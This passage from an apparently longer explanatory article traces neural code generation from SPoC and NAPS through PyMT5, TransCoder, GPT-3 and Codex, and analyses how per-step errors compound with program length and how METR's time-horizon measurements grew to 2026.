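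One failed program was meant to add up the powers of 2 from 1 to a given number. It has the right loop but increases the wrong variable on each pass, so the loop's condition never changes and the program runs forever on any positive input.

### SPoC: translating a program line by line

The strongest evidence from before 2021 on longer programs in an established general-purpose language comes from SPoC, whose C++ programs average 14.7 lines. The system receives one line of pseudocode for every line of code, together with its indentation. Kulal and colleagues illustrate this with a program that sorts a list. After reading the numbers into a list `A`, it continues:

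| Pseudocode | Control flow | C++ |
|---|---|---|
| for all elements in A | loop | `for(int i = 0; i < A.size(); i++) {` |
| set min_i to i | none | `int min_i = i;` |
| for j = i + 1 to size of A exclusive | loop inside the loop | `for(int j = i+1; j < A.size(); j++) {` |
| set min_i to j if A[min_i] > A[j] | branch inside both | `if(A[min_i] > A[j]) { min_i = j; }` |
| swap A[i], A[min_i] | call, in the outer loop | `swap(A[i], A[min_i]);` |

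For each position in the list, the inner loop finds the smallest number from that position to the end, and `swap` moves that number into place. A program like this, with a branch inside two nested loops, is well beyond what the Karel network could produce.

An LSTM with attention translates each line separately, proposing 100 candidates and a probability for each. The probability of a whole program is the product of the probabilities of its lines. With 15 lines there are 100¹⁵, or 10³⁰, possible programs, so the system goes through them in order, starting with the most probable.

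Suppose a program has three lines, whose best candidates have probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8. The system first tries the program made of these three, which has a probability of 0.432. If that program fails, the system next tries the most probable program that replaces one line with its second candidate. If the second candidates have probabilities of 0.05, 0.3 and 0.1, the system changes the middle line, which gives 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.216. Each attempt requires one compilation and a run on the public tests.

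During this search, 88.7% of the failures were programs that did not compile. The translator handles each line without seeing the rest, so lines that are correct individually may not fit together. In one case the pseudocode specified three whole numbers, `l`, `p` and `q`, but the translator declared `a`, `p` and `q`. The next line read a value into `l`, which had not been declared.

Kulal and colleagues used these errors to guide the search, but the line number in the compiler's message was wrong 21.7% of the time. In the example above, the compiler reported an error on the line that uses `l`, while the mistake was in the line before. One of their methods trains a network to predict the faulty line from the message, the code and the pseudocode, and then makes the current translation of that line less likely. The other compiles only the beginning of the program. If that fails, the system can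 rule out every program with the same beginning.

The second method helped with a branch whose pseudocode was "if s is half". The correct condition compares the text `s` with the word "half", but the translator ranked `s / 2 == 0` and `s % 2 == 0` higher. The ordinary search took 1,511 attempts to reach the correct condition, and the improved one took 413. But in the case of the missing `l`, the guessing network marked the wrong line as the error and the search failed, although the ordinary search would have succeeded within 80 attempts.

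With the better of the two methods, 44.7% of the programs passed all public and hidden tests within 100 attempts. Kulal and colleagues give the success rate without search as 25.6% in the abstract and 24.6% in the introduction. Neither figure is for a single test set, since the rate was 17.8% on the set of unfamiliar problems and 30.7% on the set by unfamiliar annotators. The sets share 186 programs and together have 3,386, so their combined rate could be at most about 25.5%, if all the shared programs had failed. So 24.6% fits the two sets combined, and 25.6% is probably a slip.

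Search added about 20 percentage points, but more attempts could not have solved everything, because in 44.8% of the programs for unfamiliar problems, at least one line had no correct translation among its 100 candidates. Yet the first candidate was right for roughly 85% of all lines.

Zhong, Stern and Klein (2020), in *Semantic Scaffolds for Pseudocode-to-Code Generation*, improved the search by choosing a scaffold, an outline of how the parts of the program fit together, before choosing the lines of code. This raised the success rate within 100 candidates by 10 percentage points. On unfamiliar problems, the method needed only 11 candidates to match the earlier system's results with 3,000. Much of the difficulty had evidently been making the lines consistent with one another.

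### Who decided where the loops went?

SPoC's pseudocode averages 7.86 tokens per line, and the code 9.08, so the description is nearly as long as the program. In the same style, the running example would be:

```
set total to 0
for all elements x in A
    if x is greater than 1000 and x is even
        add x to total
print total
```

Whoever writes this has already decided that the program needs a loop, a branch inside it and a running total, and the indentation shows where the loop ends. The original request, to return the sum of the even numbers above 1,000, contains none of these decisions. The remaining work is to write each step in correct C++ and make the steps fit together, which was hard enough that more than half the programs failed.

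Kulal and colleagues chose this set-up because input-output examples give little information about a program's steps. They also left out programs with features that were hard to describe consistently, such as classes and `switch` statements, so SPoC covers only part of C++.

A failure on NAPS shows what could happen when the description didn't give the steps. The task was to return the factorial of the smaller of two numbers, which means multiplying together all the whole numbers from 1 up to it. The human solution has a branch to find the smaller number and a loop to do the multiplication. The description mentions neither, and the network wrote a single line:

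```
return (min(var1, var0) * 2)
```

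## Why did success fall as programs grew longer?

One wrong line can make a whole program fail, so longer programs have more ways to go wrong. If a system gets each line right with probability p, independently of the other lines, it gets an n-line program right with probability pⁿ. On SPoC, the C++ dataset with pseudocode for every line, about 25% of programs were right without search. The dataset's programs average 14.7 lines, and 0.91^14.7 is 0.25, so this success rate corresponds to getting 91% of the lines right.

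Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find the length H at which a system succeeds with probability s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

The last column of this table uses s = 0.5:

| Chance per line | 6 lines | 15 lines | 50 lines | 200 lines | Length with even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 91% | 57% | 24% | 0.9% | almost 0 | 7 lines |
| 99% | 94% | 86% | 61% | 13% | 69 lines |
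| 99.9% | 99% | 99% | 95% | 82% | 693 lines |

Raising a system's accuracy per line from 99% to 99.9% only slightly improves its chance of writing a six-line function correctly, but it lets the system write programs ten times as long with the same chance of success as before.

### Where independence fails

Kulal and colleagues also measured the accuracy of single lines by substituting each translated line into the correct program and running the tests. Between 84% and 87% of the lines passed. If errors were independent, 8% to 13% of programs averaging 14.7 lines would have every line right. The actual figures were higher, at 18.2% for unfamiliar problems and 32.0% for unfamiliar annotators.

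One reason is that the programs vary in length, from 1 line to 457. If each line has an 85% chance of being correct, a 5-line program succeeds 44% of the time and a 25-line program 2% of the time. Those two rates average 23%, but a program of their average length, 15 lines, succeeds 9% of the time.

Errors also cluster in difficult programs. A system might get 97% of the lines right in half the programs and 73% in the other half. The average is still 85%, but if each program has 15 lines, 32% of the programs would have no errors.

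Lines that are right individually can also clash, which has a smaller effect in the other direction. When Kulal and colleagues combined the first translations into whole programs, 17.8% and 30.7% worked, slightly fewer than the 18.2% and 32.0% in which every line was right. The loss is small partly because the test of single lines already catches many clashes. For example, a line that declares `a` instead of `l` fails that test because it breaks the original program.

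Even with 100 candidates per line, a perfect search could have solved at most 55.2% of the programs for unfamiliar problems. That limit corresponds to a 96% chance that a line has at least one correct candidate, so a 4% chance of having none was enough to put almost half the programs out of reach.

### Accuracy by program size

Kulal and colleagues broke their results down by the number of wrong lines in a program, not by its length. Yin and Neubig plotted their scores against the size of the reference program's syntax tree, and performance fell on both Django and HearthStone as the trees grew.

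"A Syntactic Neural Model for General-Purpose Code Generation" still described its system as robust on long code, because its BLEU score on HearthStone stayed at around 50 for trees of 200 nodes. This seems generous, since the system averaged 75.8 and even the retrieval baseline, which matched no cards exactly, scored 62.5. The test set also had only 66 cards, so there can't have been many of any particular size.

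The system matched 71.6% of the Django lines, which take 20.3 actions on average, and 16.2% of the HearthStone cards, which take 141.7. By the formula above, this is equivalent to getting each action right 98.4% of the time on Django and 98.7% on HearthStone. At the Django rate, the system would have matched about 10% of the HearthStone cards, so the larger number of actions is enough to account for the whole gap.

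This doesn't prove that the two tasks were equally hard. Much of a card's code follows a template, so many of the 142 actions were easy, and the system must have been less reliable on the rest.

### Why were single steps wrong?

The arithmetic explains why small error rates matter so much in long programs, but not where the errors came from.

Some of the failures came from a lack of data. The HearthStone dataset has 533 training pairs and Django has 16,000. The best evidence comes from Bunel and colleagues' experiments with Karel, a robot programming language, because they changed only the amount of data. Their supervised network got nearly six times as many programs right with a million training programs as with 10,000.

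Longer programs can hide the benefit of more training data. Ling and colleagues' system scored almost the same on the Magic: The Gathering cards as on HearthStone, despite having far more training data for Magic. But the Magic classes average 30.4 lines, compared with 7.7 for HearthStone, so the two scores correspond to about 90% accuracy per line on Magic and 67% on HearthStone. Part of this difference is probably due to the programming languages, since the Magic cards are in Java, which needs more routine lines than the Python used for HearthStone.

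The LSTM's memory is a weaker explanation. Details can fade from its fixed-size state over a long sequence, which would explain why Yin and Neubig's parent feeding helped mainly on HearthStone's larger trees, but that gain was fewer than four cards. Most programs in SPoC still failed even though the LSTM translated each line separately, from about 8 tokens of pseudocode. Replacing the LSTM was not enough by itself either, since the standard transformer that Sun and colleagues tested on HearthStone scored 10.6%, less than Yin and Neubig's LSTM.

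Names have to stay consistent across lines, and longer programs have more places where they can go wrong. Even the six-line example function uses `numbers`, `kept` and `n` a total of six times after introducing them. Zhong and colleagues got better results on SPoC by outlining programs before choosing the lines, which suggests that such consistency mattered.

The descriptions of longer programs also tended to leave out more detail. Django has 2.9 characters of code for each token of description, and HearthStone has 9.2. The pseudocode datasets show the same contrast, with 1.16 tokens of code per token of pseudocode in SPoC and 3.26 in the human-written part of NAPS, the dataset of contest solutions.

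NAPS programs average 21.7 lines. If a model got each line right 91% of the time, as on SPoC, it would solve 13% of programs that long. The best NAPS model solved only 8.8%, even though it could use tests to choose among 64 candidates, an advantage the model that scored 25% on SPoC did not have. Length therefore explains much of the difference between the two scores. Vaguer descriptions probably explain some of the rest, though the NAPS model also had far fewer human descriptions to learn from.

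### A test with simple instructions

In 2021, OpenAI's researchers ran a test on Codex that removes most of these explanations. They wrote 13 simple operations on a string, each with one line of description and one line of Python. They then combined several of them into a single docstring, the description at the top of a function. A request with three operations might ask the model to convert the string to lower case, remove every "e", and remove the first and last two characters:

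```python
def string_manipulation(s):
    s = s.lower()
    s = s.replace("e", "")
    s = s[2:-2]
    return s
```

The pass rate of the 12-billion-parameter Codex fell by a factor of roughly two to three with each added operation. Going from one operation to five adds four, which lowers the pass rate by a factor of roughly 16 (2⁴) to 81 (3⁴). Even if Codex always got one-operation requests right, it would get five-operation requests right only about 1% to 6% of the time.

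The decline is much steeper than independent errors would produce if single operations were easy for the model. If each operation succeeded 90% of the time, for example, a program with five would succeed 59% of the time. Each added operation probably also made mistakes in the others more likely.

Each docstring given to Codex listed every step in order, so the model had nothing to fill in. The code needs only one main variable, `s`, which leaves little room for inconsistent names. Codex had trained on hundreds of millions of lines of Python, and as a transformer it could draw directly on any part of the docstring. LSTMs and small datasets therefore do not fully explain the difficulty with long programs. "Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" notes that a human programmer who can chain two such operations can chain any number of them.

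The test put unrelated operations together at random, while programs in Codex's training data combine lines in familiar ways. The test therefore measures how well Codex followed a list of instructions more than how well it wrote typical code, and the result doesn't mean that Codex failed on every five-line program.

### Task lengths from GPT-2 to 2026

Lines of code are a poor measure for comparing models over many years, because later models also search through projects, run programs and fix errors. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, instead measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, used 170 tasks, mostly in software, and gave most of them to human professionals to find out how long they took. For each model they then fitted the curve

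P(success) = σ(β · (log h − log t))

where t is the human time for a task, β sets how steeply success falls with length, and σ converts any number into a probability, with 0 becoming one half. A model therefore has even odds on tasks of length h, which METR calls its 50% time horizon.

Kwa and colleagues also tested old models, so we can place 2020 on the same scale. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* and Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) give more recent figures.

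| Model | Year | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 9 seconds |
| o3 | 2025 | 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | about 12 hours |

The first two figures are rough. The original GPT-3 was no longer available, so Kwa and colleagues tested a later model that OpenAI advertised as equivalent. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks, it re-estimated only 14 of 33 models, not including GPT-2 or GPT-3.

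The shortest tasks also involve very little programming. In one, people pick out the shell script from four files, including `run.sh` and `run.txt`, which takes them about 3 seconds. People took 56 minutes to write a Python script that converts data from one format to another, after working out the rules from examples. A 9-second horizon puts GPT-3 well below reliable programming on this scale, because nobody could type even the six-line example function in that time. It doesn't rule out GPT-3 writing such a function, since models write much faster than people and may have memorized common functions.

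From 2019 to early 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months. In November 2026, METR published an update with longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length now doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week is about 70,000 times GPT-2's time horizon of 2 seconds.

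Estimates at this end of the scale are uncertain. Cotra notes that the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the older set had few long enough tasks. METR considered any measurement above 16 hours on that set unreliable.

Models have also become better at recovering from mistakes. Kwa and colleagues examined 31 failed runs by a version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, a later model. GPT-4 kept repeating a failed action in 12 of its runs, and o1 did so in 2. When a model can notice and fix an error, one wrong line no longer ruins the program, and pⁿ no longer describes the success rate well.

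Success also falls more gradually with length than pⁿ predicts. If independent errors were the only cause, the length for 50% success would be ln(0.5)/ln(0.8), or 3.1, times the length for 80% success. Kwa and colleagues found a factor of 4 to 6. As with SPoC, one likely reason is that some tasks are much harder than others of the same length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on every task, all six runs would be expected to succeed on only 1 task in 64.

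Tasks in ordinary work are often less clearly defined than METR's. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's results with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the estimates are 33 times as long as the tasks at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. The estimates extend METR's results with scores from other benchmarks, which may explain part of the gap. But METR's own update also found weaknesses where the answer is hard to check. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

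### Do errors still compound?

Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs no planning. The model receives a list of common words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In every turn it gets one of the words, looks up the word's number and adds that number to a running total. This resembles a loop that updates a variable, except that the model has to carry out the steps itself.

All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first step. Yet Qwen3-32B, the best of the models that answered without reasoning first, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Its accuracy on individual steps also declined over time, which the simple formula doesn't account for.

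To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier turns. When that record contained no errors, the largest models were still nearly perfect at turn 100. The more errors the researchers inserted, the more new ones the models made. This effect, which they call self-conditioning, did not shrink in larger models. Self-conditioning could help explain the steep decline in the Codex test, since Codex also generated each line with its own earlier lines as part of the input, but nobody has shown that it does.

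Models that reason before answering did not have this problem in the experiment. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would mean about one mistake in 10,000 steps. The comparison isn't perfect, because a model can add numbers in any order and so doesn't strictly need each result before the next step.

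*LEAD* (2026), however, reports that accuracy still drops quickly over long sequences of simple steps, and that larger models make fewer errors per step but those errors still compound. According to the paper, stable results require splitting a task into parts.

In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) tested a calculation in which every step depends on the one before. They had gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, compute MD5 hashes using 196 calls to simple tools per run. The tools did the arithmetic, but the model had to call them in the right order and pass four large numbers from each round to the next. If the model got each call right 99% of the time, only 14% of runs would succeed. On one provider's servers, 21 of the 34 runs that produced an answer were right (62%), which corresponds to 99.75% accuracy per call.

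That figure leaves out another 71 runs on the same servers that never produced an answer, some of which the researchers had stopped during development. Counting all 105 runs, 20% succeeded.

The failures followed patterns. Nearly half of the 71 unfinished runs stopped within the first 24 calls. In seven long runs, the model skipped rounds 40 to 47 of the 64, a gap that none of the successful runs had. Success also depended heavily on whether the model could see its earlier reasoning. When Pai and Xian removed that reasoning between calls, the same model almost always failed on the same input.

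## What did transformers trained on public code add during 2020?

Systems that wrote Python before 2020 had little training data because suitable pairs of descriptions and code were scarce. GitHub held hundreds of millions of functions, but most had no description. During 2020, several research groups trained transformers on this code using tasks that didn't require descriptions.

These transformers also dropped the built-in grammar. *PYMT5* (Clement, Timcheck and colleagues, 2020) treats Python as fundamentally no different from English. Code and descriptions both become sequences of tokens from one vocabulary, and the network has to learn from examples that a colon follows the first line of a loop. *IntelliCode Compose* (Svyatkovskiy, Deng and colleagues, 2020) explains that working with plain text also helps in a code editor, because a parser usually can't build a correct syntax tree from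 incomplete code that somebody is still typing.

### PyMT5: whole functions from docstrings

PyMT5, which Clement and colleagues at Microsoft presented in October 2020, came closest to the task of turning a description into a Python function. It is an encoder-decoder transformer with 374 million parameters. The researchers downloaded 112,000 mainly Python projects from GitHub that had at least ten stars and had changed within the past five years. After removing duplicate files, they extracted 26 million functions, of which 7.7 million had a docstring. About 44% of the docstrings were a single line.

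The training had two stages. In the first, Clement and colleagues removed random runs of up to three tokens from whole files, and the network had to restore them. With two lines of the running example, which adds up the even numbers above 1,000 in a list, the exercise could look like this:

```
input:    for n in (gap 1):
              if n > (gap 2) n % 2 == 0:
output:   (gap 1) numbers  (gap 2) 1000 and
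```

To fill the first gap, the network has to find the name `numbers` in the line above the loop. It cannot determine the exact limit in the second gap unless the file mentions it elsewhere, but it can learn that a number and a word such as `and` belong there. Every file can supply such exercises, with or without docstrings. The first stage used 27 GB of code and took three weeks on 16 graphics processors (GPUs). In a separate experiment on writing docstrings, a network that had completed this stage learned 25 times faster than one that started from random settings.

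The second stage used single functions, each divided into the signature (the first line, with the function's name and inputs), the docstring and the body. The network received one or two of these parts and had to write some or all of the rest, which gives 12 exercises. A comment at the top of the input, such as `# target signature and body`, specified which parts to write.

Clement and colleagues supplied only the docstring in some exercises because a name like `sum_large_evens` almost reveals the task, so a network that always received the signature might learn to ignore the docstring. Before this stage, they also converted every function into a syntax tree and back into text, which removed syntax errors and differences in layout. This step applied Python's grammar to the training data, but the grammar no longer restricted what the model could output.

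Two of PyMT5's published outputs contain the conditions from the running example. The network wrote `(example % 2) == 0` for "even" and `number > 1000` for "greater than 1000". Each condition tests one item from a list, so the code also has to go through the list. The variable names differ, so the two conditions seem to come from separate functions, and PyMT5 may never have had to combine them. Clement and colleagues chose these examples themselves, so they show that the network could write such code but not that it usually did.

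The overall scores are for writing a function's body from its signature and docstring. Clement and colleagues compared PyMT5 with versions of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, that they trained on the same task. CodeSearchNet is a public collection of functions with their documentation.

| Test functions | Model | BLEU | Valid Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.29 million from their own collection | GPT-2, from random settings | 5.60 | 85% |
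| the same | GPT-2, first trained on English | 5.63 | 86% |
| the same | PyMT5 | 10.6 | 93.6% |
| CodeSearchNet | GPT-2, from random settings | 2.8 | 77.2% |
| CodeSearchNet | PyMT5 | 8.59 | 92.1% |

PyMT5's more impressive result is its share of valid Python. In the 2022 experiments on built-in grammars, 92% of the output generated without a grammar was valid, but most of those outputs were single lines. PyMT5 reached the same level with whole functions. This supports the view that a grammar mainly reduces the amount of training data a network needs, and that a network trained on millions of examples can do without one.

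PyMT5's BLEU score of 8.59 is extremely low. In the section on measurement, the correct program with two renamed variables scored 47.3. Some of PyMT5's functions may still have been right, because many different functions can satisfy a one-line docstring. But Clement and colleagues never ran them, so how many worked is unknown.

The comparison with GPT-2 doesn't show which part of PyMT5's method helped. PyMT5 had a different architecture, pretraining on raw code and a wider range of training tasks. It was also trained with at least eight times as much GPU time. Lack of training may not explain the gap, though, because the GPT-2 models predicted the next token of the test functions at least as well as PyMT5. Starting from a model already trained on English made almost no difference.

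Function length seems to have affected scores here too. CodeSearchNet leaves out functions that have fewer than three lines or "test" in their names. When Clement and colleagues filtered their own test set the same way, PyMT5's score on a measure of shared token sequences fell from 32.2 to 26.1, close to the 24.8 it got on CodeSearchNet. They conclude that short functions and tests are easier to write.

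### Searching, completing and translating code

Other systems of 2020 used similar training for different tasks. Feng, Guo and colleagues (2020) trained CodeBERT, a transformer with 125 million parameters, on functions in six programming languages, 2.1 million with documentation and 6.4 million without. It was trained to fill in missing tokens and to detect tokens that a simpler model had replaced with plausible alternatives.

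CodeBERT is only an encoder. It estimates how well a description matches a piece of code, which makes it useful for search. In one test, it had to find the right Python function for a description among 1,000 candidates. The score for each description was 1 divided by the rank given to the right function, so second place scored 1/2. CodeBERT averaged 0.87, compared with 0.81 for a similar network first trained only on ordinary text. Feng and colleagues also added a decoder that wrote documentation for existing code, but neither task required the system to write a program.

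IntelliCode Compose, Microsoft's tool for completing code as a programmer types, wrote code, but usually no more than a line at a time. Svyatkovskiy and colleagues trained its network, a version of GPT-2, from scratch on 1.2 billion lines of code, 240 million of them in Python. Its Python suggestions were on average 86.7% similar to what the programmer had written, measured by how many characters one would have to change. The best of three simple models based on counting short token sequences reached 59.7%.

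When Svyatkovskiy and colleagues let the tool continue to the end of a statement, 93% of its Python suggestions were syntactically correct, and roughly half of the failures they looked at were just unfinished. In trials inside Microsoft, programmers accepted about 10% of the suggestions they saw. The accepted suggestions averaged 25 characters, slightly shorter than the line `if n > 1000 and n % 2 == 0:`.

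Similarity is a lenient way to score code. Svyatkovskiy and colleagues give the example of a suggestion that calls `AdamOptimizer` where the programmer wanted `GradientDescentOptimizer`. The two are different methods for training a network, but the lines look much alike, and a programmer could easily correct the name. Scoring by similarity makes sense for a tool whose user checks every line, but it doesn't help estimate how often the tool could produce a working function by itself.

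IntelliCode Compose could not have learned to follow descriptions, because Svyatkovskiy and colleagues replaced all comments and docstrings in its training data with a placeholder. They also replaced most text strings and the less common numbers. They made all these replacements because programmers sometimes leave passwords and other secrets in these parts of their code. They show a suggestion from Tabnine, a competing product, that contains part of such a string.

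The strongest tested results came from TransCoder, which Lachaux, Roziere and colleagues (2020) describe in *Unsupervised Translation of Programming Languages*. TransCoder translates functions between C++, Java and Python. It learned this from GitHub code in the three languages without any pairs of equivalent functions:

1. The network first fills in missing tokens in code from all three languages. Words such as `for`, `while` and `if`, which the languages share, help it to represent similar code in similar ways.
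2. It then restores functions in which some tokens are missing or out of order, so that its decoder learns to write whole functions.
3. Finally, it translates a Python function into C++, however badly, and trains on turning that C++ back into the original Python. It does the same in the other directions. As the translations into one language improve, they provide better training material for the translations out of it.

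For testing, Lachaux and colleagues collected 852 functions that exist in all three languages on GeeksforGeeks, a website with programming exercises. They ran each translation and counted it as correct if it returned the same outputs as the reference for every test input:

| Translation | Exact match | BLEU | Correct, one attempt | At least one of 25 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C++ to Python | 6.7% | 70.1 | 44.5% | 67.2% |
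| Java to Python | 3.7% | 68.1 | 35.0% | 68.7% |

Many of the extra successes with 25 candidates came from small changes. For example, dividing whole numbers in Java gives a whole number, but Python's `/` can give a fraction, so a correct translation often needs `//`. When the system chose the most probable of ten candidates, 49.0% of its Java-to-Python translations were correct, compared with 38.3% for a program that followed handwritten rules.

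These were real Python functions that worked when researchers ran them. TransCoder could also handle fairly complex control flow. It correctly translated one Python function with two `for` loops, each containing `while` loops, into C++. But the original function already contained every loop, branch and call in the right order. Like SPoC's line-by-line pseudocode, it specified what the program should do at each step, so the network only had to express those steps in another language.

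### The demonstration in May 2020

At Build, Microsoft's conference for software developers, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman showed a transformer that generated Python from natural-language descriptions. According to WIRED, OpenAI had fine-tuned it on code from GitHub. A viewer wrote in the forum thread *Did anyone see the OpenAI code generation demo* that the input was a function's name and a comment, and that the model kept track of context across functions, which suggests that it could call a function it had written earlier.

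In a column that week, VentureBeat (2020) called the demonstration incredible to see but "not terribly practical". OpenAI does not seem to have published any test of the model, so viewers had little evidence to judge it by. A commenter on dmm's (2020) blog post *OpenAI code generation breakthrough* argued that the result was probably real, because Altman had a reputation to lose, but not necessarily ready for everyday use.

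The result probably was real, but a demonstration doesn't show how many attempts failed. If a model writes a correct program for only 2% of requests, someone who tries 100 different requests has an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of getting at least one success to show. The presenter also chooses the tasks. A few good examples therefore prove that a model can sometimes write such programs, but they are almost no evidence of how often it does.

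The same problem affects the programs written by GPT-3 that people shared that summer. GPT-3, OpenAI's much larger general language model, was not built for programming, but its training data included some code, according to Microsoft's *Understand OpenAI code generation capabilities*. Chen and colleagues at OpenAI recall that in their early experiments GPT-3 could write simple programs from Python docstrings. They call this ability rudimentary, but found it exciting because nobody had trained the model for it. In *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021) describe the evidence for GPT-3's programming ability as anecdotal and set out to measure that ability.

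### How these models scored in 2021

Once researchers had Python datasets with tests, they tried them on models that existed in 2020 or were close relatives of those models:

| Test | Model | Attempts per problem | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | GPT, 12 billion parameters | 1 | 0% |
| HumanEval | Tabnine's largest free model | 1 | 2.6% |
| HumanEval | Tabnine's largest free model | 100 | 7.6% |
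| APPS | GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters, with extra training | 1 | 0.68% |
| APPS | GPT-3, about 175 billion parameters | 1 | 0.06% |

The first row needs some care because Chen and colleagues report no separate score for the full GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. They write in their summary that GPT-3 solves 0% of HumanEval, but the largest GPT model in their chart has 12 billion parameters. The full model may have solved a few problems, which would fit their remark about simple programs from docstrings. Smaller GPT models, in the same size range as GPT-Neo (a 2021 model trained partly on code), stayed near 0% even with 100 attempts per problem.

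Tabnine's 2.6% corresponds to about 4 of the 164 problems, and 7.6% to about 12. The low score isn't surprising, because the product wasn't meant to write whole functions. *Towards a question answering assistant for software development* (2021) describes it as a commercial tool that used GPT-2 to suggest short pieces of code and didn't attempt to complete a whole line. Chen and colleagues tested it in 2021, and the company may have improved the model since 2020.

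Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-3 on APPS, giving it an instruction and two solved problems as examples. It solved 3 of the 5,000 test problems. Two were simple tasks, such as turning a formula into code. The third was harder, but GPT-3 may have memorized the answer or guessed it from hints in the question.

About 59% of GPT-3's programs for the introductory problems contained syntax errors, some of them in code that would otherwise have worked. These errors explain only part of the poor result. GPT-3 solved 2 of the 1,000 problems with the 41% of its programs that were valid, so at the same rate it would have solved about 5 if every program had been valid.

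The largest GPT-2 solved 13 of the same 1,000 problems, and 34 of the full 5,000 test problems, with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters. Hendrycks and colleagues had trained it on 30 GB of Python from GitHub, then fine-tuned it on 5,000 separate training problems. Training on code evidently mattered more than size for writing programs, although practice with the problem format may explain some of GPT-2's advantage. This version of GPT-2 dates from 2021, but a similar model would have been feasible in 2020, because the original network was released in 2019 and public Python code was already plentiful.

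One of GPT-2's correct programs counts how many substrings of a string of digits form an even number. It uses two nested `for` loops with a branch inside the inner one. The outer loop sets where a substring starts, and the inner loop sets where it ends. If the resulting number is even, the branch adds 1 to the count.

The program passed all 18 tests. Unlike the pseudocode in SPoC, the description has no instructions to go through the string or keep a count, so the network had to supply the control flow itself. The network may have memorized the program, although Hendrycks and colleagues had removed GitHub projects whose text suggested they contained solutions to common exercises. They also argue that pure memorization would have produced similar scores at every level of difficulty, whereas GPT-2 solved 1.3% of the introductory problems, 0.7% of the intermediate ones and none of the hardest.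 This argument is weakened by the possibility that there are fewer copies of solutions to hard problems online.

Another GPT-2 program looks just as competent but fails every test. The task is to count certain pairs of sorted lists. The program defines a helper function that calculates the number of ways to choose r things from n, with a branch for impossible values, and calls it twice in its last line. The helper suits the problem, but the program passes it the wrong numbers. A model like this could therefore write a helper function, though it had probably learned this one as a stock piece of contest code.

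Even the 34 successes may be slightly too many. Some APPS problems have only two or three tests, so a program that always prints "YES" can pass by luck. Hendrycks and colleagues checked GPT-Neo's 18 passing solutions to such problems and found 9 wrong. They put the resulting error at about 1% or less, but that is a share of all problems with so few tests, most of which the model failed. GPT-Neo passed the tests on only 56 problems in total, so the 9 wrong solutions would make up 16% of its apparent successes.

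GPT-3 did much better with thousands of attempts. In *Programming Puzzles*, Schuster, Kalyan and colleagues (2021) gave it short Python functions and asked for an input that makes each function return `True`. One puzzle requires a list of ten numbers in which the fourth number occurs exactly twice, and `[1,2,3,4,5]*2` is a valid answer. With up to 10,000 attempts per puzzle and its own earlier solutions as examples, GPT-3 solved 60% of 30 puzzles. Given six minutes per puzzle, programmers with less than three years of Python experience solved 76%, and more experienced programmers solved 87%.

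These puzzles reveal little about turning natural-language descriptions into programs, because the request is written in code. GPT-3's answers also had to be single expressions, which ruled out ordinary `for` loops and `if` statements spread over several lines. The experiment does show how much a large number of attempts can achieve when a computer can check every answer.

GPT-3 could also take in only about 4 KB of Python code at once, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in Visual Studio Magazine's *GitHub Copilot AI Improved, Offered as API* (2021). Short test problems don't reveal this limit, but most of the functions in a typical project would not have fit, since 4 KB is enough for only about 25 functions as short as the running example. The limit was so low partly because GPT-3 split text into tokens in a way that suited English. Chen and colleagues found that Python's indentation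 used up many tokens, and that adding special tokens for runs of spaces let them represent the same code with about 30% fewer.

### What researchers had expected

Few of these scores look impressive, but many researchers at the time still thought automatic programming was years away. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a spring 2016 survey that asked people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences when AI would reach various milestones. One was writing concise, efficient and readable Python code for simple algorithms like quicksort. Quicksort picks one item from a list, divides the rest into smaller and larger items, and calls itself on both parts, so a typical version needs recursion and a branch.

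The 36 researchers who answered this question gave a median forecast of 8.2 years, or about the middle of 2024, for an even chance of it happening. The median forecast was the same for machines that could handle telephone banking as well as human staff.

The survey's task differs from writing code from a description, because the system would receive only a specification of what counts as a sorted list and several examples of lists being sorted by quicksort, and would have to work out the method from these. But the question didn't rule out training on public code, which contains many copies of quicksort. A network trained on those copies has a much easier task than one that must discover the algorithm, and the respondents may not have had that kind of training in mind.

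By late 2019, forecasts for several near-term milestones had moved earlier, according to a new survey that included some of the same people (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022, *Forecasting AI Progress*). The recursive sorting function that Austin and colleagues published in August 2021 is about as complex as quicksort. If it counts, the quicksort milestone was reached roughly three years before the median forecast.

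## What changed in 2021 with larger models and more code?

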